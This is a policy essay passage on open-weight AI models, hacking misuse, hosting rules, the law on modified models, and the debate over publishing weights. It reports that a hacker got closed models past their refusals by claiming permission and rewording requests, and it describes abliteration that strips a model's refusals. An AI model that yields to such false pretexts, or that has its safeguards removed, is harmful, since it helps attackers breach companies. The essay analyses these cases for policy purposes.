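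Vetting customers helps where refusals work badly, because a security tester and a criminal may type the same request and a model can't verify which of them is authorised. Uren describes a young man in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told them he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Checking a customer's identity and employer gives a company evidence from outside the conversation, though customers can still deceive it and thieves can steal approved accounts.

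Hosted models may refuse to help defenders who lack approval, as they refused Hugging Face after the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Brockman advises them to apply for OpenAI's vetted programme in advance. Either step would have helped Hugging Face, but a volunteer who maintains free software may have neither the hardware to run a capable model nor an employer to vouch for them.

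Vetting also restricts only the company that does it. Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models in building browser exploits lasted four to five months.

### What a hosting site can do

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas' record of the site's rules. The policy is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by late October 2026. Hugging Face can remove an upload or suspend the account behind it.

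In October 2026, Hugging Face took down the GLM-5.3 model marketed for offensive hacking, but that label alone can't explain the removal. Other models marketed for attack were still online, according to Stokel-Walker's article of 11 November. One was another uncensored version of GLM-5.3, whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face may have acted on a complaint about one model, or may not have reviewed the others.

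The maker of the deleted model released another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused 7.5% of harmful requests by the maker's own count. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Such conditions can create a record of who downloaded the file, but they don't stop anyone willing to accept them.

The word "designed" makes the rule hard to apply, because a host can't tell from the weights why someone removed a model's refusals. The host can look for other evidence of purpose, such as training on exploit code, attack tools packaged with the model or the maker's advertising. Even the advertising can be ambiguous, because security professionals use "offensive" for authorised attacks that test a client's defences. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, who worries about the mass distribution of these models, accepts that they help professionals investigate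 vulnerabilities.

Other rules don't depend on purpose. Hugging Face requires uploaders to minimise the risk that a model "could be used" to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, which ConductAtlas labels as a duty of Australian users. Applied to hacking, such a test would cover nearly every capable programming model, with or without refusals. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* are narrower. They prohibit content that directly supports an unlawful attack already causing technical harm, with an exception for material that had a legitimate use beforehand. This protects researchers, but the rule doesn't apply until an attack is already causing harm.

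A workable rule for Hugging Face might consider both what a model can do and its purpose. The site could leave small uncensored models alone and require identity checks for an uncensored copy of any model that can build working exploits. This would reduce the number of uploads whose purpose staff have to judge. Staff would still need to know which model an upload came from. Casper and colleagues describe methods that can infer this from the upload's weights, which could help find altered and renamed copies, but the computing needed to test thousands of models remains an obstacle.

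A company can get a model taken down more easily if it has a copyright complaint. Hugging Face's set procedure lets the uploader contest a takedown and then gives the complainant 14 US business days to take legal action. Meta could use its licence against altered Llama models, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under a licence that allows anyone to modify it, so the company has no comparable complaint against someone who removes the model's refusals.

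A model file that contains a Trojan is easier to judge, because there is no legitimate reason for the Trojan to be there. Hugging Face disabled all five doctored models that Malspark found in November, but one copy was still available through Ollama on 28 November, when Faisal (2026) wrote about them in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

Under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to imitate real people. Users organised to save them, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*). Hugging Face later removed some sexual deepfake tools after journalists reported them, but many others remained (Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*). Most of the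 users identified in the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts. Takedowns can make a model harder for casual users to find, but they seldom stop an organised group with advance notice.

### Who is legally responsible for a modified model?

Current laws put duties on large developers and punish people who use a model to commit crimes, but they mostly don't cover people who remove a model's refusals and publish the result.

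The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. These took effect on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model or has it developed and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. They must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence.

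The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must also test the model against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model, but no trained refusals are known to meet that standard once the weights are public.

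The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a person who modifies a model as a new provider if:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original took, the guidelines use a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 chip hours. If every chip had done 10¹⁵ calculations a second without pause, the total would be:

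2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ calculations

That is about a four-hundredth of the higher fallback figure and a quarter of the lower one. Someone who did the same and uploaded the result would almost certainly not become a provider. Even modifiers who exceed the threshold take on duties only for their own changes. The threshold suits extensive retraining that adds ability, but because it measures effort, it misses the removal of refusals, which takes very little.

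Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and doesn't act quickly. But a language model isn't illegal merely because it doesn't refuse requests.

No US federal statute specifically assigns responsibility for a modified model. Federal law punishes fraud and breaking into computers, whichever model the criminal used, and a tuner who deliberately helped with a particular crime could be charged with aiding it. Proving intent is much harder when the tuner has published the model for anyone to download.

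California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. That threshold is ten times the EU figure. These developers must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of that. A person who abliterates somebody else's model uses far too little computing to count as a developer under this law. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

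The federal government has also acted without a law of this kind, pulling Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). A government can have a closed model withdrawn because a company runs it on known servers, but no order could recall an open-weights model such as GLM-5.3.

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that in July the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over Chinese models and additions to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to listed companies. The stated complaint was distillation, or training a model on the answers of someone else's model, not the removal of safeguards. Officials were also reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would restrict law-abiding organizations such as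 hospitals and software firms, but would do little to stop a criminal who had downloaded a copy.

**China.** Interim rules in force since August 2023 apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a modified model for Chinese users is therefore responsible for its output, even if someone else built the model. The rules exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there, so they do little to protect foreigners harmed by a model downloaded from a Chinese company.

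Uren also cites reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including new open-weight models. He doubts that the Chinese government will remain comfortable with its companies publishing powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. Such restrictions could reduce the supply of new models to tune, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They wouldn't affect models already released.

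### Should developers publish the weights?

Anthropic makes the most developed case for restricting open-weight models, although it denies wanting a ban. Its chief executive calls such models "a public good" when they lack dangerous capabilities (Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*). He objects to publishing dangerous ones because nobody can monitor their use or recall them afterwards. He wants sufficiently capable models, both open and closed, to pass mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biology and alignment risks before release (李 (2026), in *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试*). He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*). Those two measures would slow rival developers but would not stop anyone from tuning a model that is already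 public.

The strength of this position is that it regulates models by how dangerous they are, so it would leave most open models alone. It also allows for a mistake, since a developer who wrongly withholds a model's weights can publish them later. But a mandatory test is a real restriction if models that fail it can't be released. A closed model could pass with the help of filters and monitoring, but an open one would have to pass without them if the testers accounted for tuning. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic's proposals would ban everything that makes open models good. That overstates the effect on models with no dangerous abilities, but it is fairly accurate for the most capable ones.

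Brockman shares Anthropic's concern but does not call for restrictions on other developers. In August he warned that an open-weight model due at the end of the month would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and he urged companies to repair their systems first. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that his post links to GLM-5.3.

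In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue for open models. He observes that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help investigate it, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did the work. Hugging Face could also run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it didn't have to send stolen passwords and attack records to another company. Ng compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on how people use it than on how it was made. He would rather hold people responsible for how they use AI than try to make the models safe.

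Z.ai applies the same reasoning to software that everyone depends on, arguing that small security teams and the maintainers of free software need strong tools as much as large companies do. With GLM-5.3 it announced a programme to check selected open-source projects for flaws. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter supporting open weights, cites the precedent of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The letter also argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

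The Hugging Face incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will handle attack code on their own hardware. It doesn't show that everyone should have one, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. The hammer comparison is also weaker for a model that can search for flaws and build exploits even if its user has little skill. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose work led to abliteration, wants researchers to look for ways to let people customise models without removing nearly every limit.

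A third group would focus on defence. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should instead tighten the security of public and private computer systems. He wants policymakers to plan for a world where everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. Saxe adds that restricting models can hurt defenders. When he wrote, defenders had lost access to Mythos, which ran on monitored servers, while attackers could run GLM-5.2 in private. He would give the best models to defenders and the companies that supply them, even if attackers sometimes got access too.

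This advice is useful whether or not restrictions work. Brockman had ChatGPT examine his simple personal website, and it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, an industry appeal, asks AI companies to provide funding and hands-on support as well as models, especially to under-resourced defenders of critical infrastructure. These defenders will need the help, because a small water company can't always take its control system offline to install a fix. Uren later wrote that Washington and Beijing may end the "golden age" of open-weight releases. If he is right, governments can at least slow the supply of stronger models, which complicates his earlier claim that the battle is unwinnable.

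### Who stands to gain?

| Who | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests for capable models | Sells closed models that compete with open ones |
| OpenAI | Limits its own strongest hacking tools; later signed the letter for open weights | Sells closed models, but has also released open ones |
| Nvidia | Against broad restrictions | Sells the chips that run open and closed models; is buying Hugging Face |
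| Z.ai | Publish the weights after a delay | Wins foreign users through openness; sells subscriptions and API access |
| Andrew Ng | Openness makes technology safer | Founded an AI education company and a fund that invests in AI start-ups |

None of the letter's original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which hadn't signed, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Uren relays an anonymous claim, first published by Axios, that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. The claim doesn't identify the labs, so it doesn't confirm or refute Amodei's denial.

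Companies that use open models also have a stake. Harry Godfrey, whose association represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, said a ban would be an existential threat to hundreds of companies (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026)). The security company CrowdStrike signed the letter in July, and in November its chief executive warned that open models were giving anyone frontier capability with "no guardrails". The two positions are compatible, but CrowdStrike also sells protection against the attackers he describes. Uren's newsletter carries sponsored interviews. These interests don't make either side's factual claims false, but they are reasons to check them.

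### The factual disagreements

Amodei agrees with the letter that open models can widen access and increase competition, but he disagrees that wider access automatically favours defenders. Saxe's best evidence for the defenders is that, as of June, they had repaired flaws found by the strongest models much faster than attackers had exploited new ones. That was before GLM-5.3, when access to the strongest models was limited. Researchers could now compare how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws with how quickly ordinary organisations repair them. If small organisations fall behind while large ones keep up, wider access would help some defenders and expose others.

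The two sides also disagree about how much one developer achieves by withholding a model if this delays attackers by only a few months. The delay would probably be longer if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, so the benefit depends partly on what the Chinese government does.

People also disagree about how well closed models keep criminals out. Anthropic reports that simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against its safeguarded models, but the Ethiopian hacker met almost no resistance from two slightly older closed models. If most criminals can get what they need by telling a hosted model a false story, restricting open weights will prevent little crime. Open models will become a more important way around hosted safeguards if those safeguards improve.

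How much a delay helps may also depend on the type of misuse. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to its customers within days. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, so a few months' delay might give defenders enough time to prepare for a new hacking tool but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.
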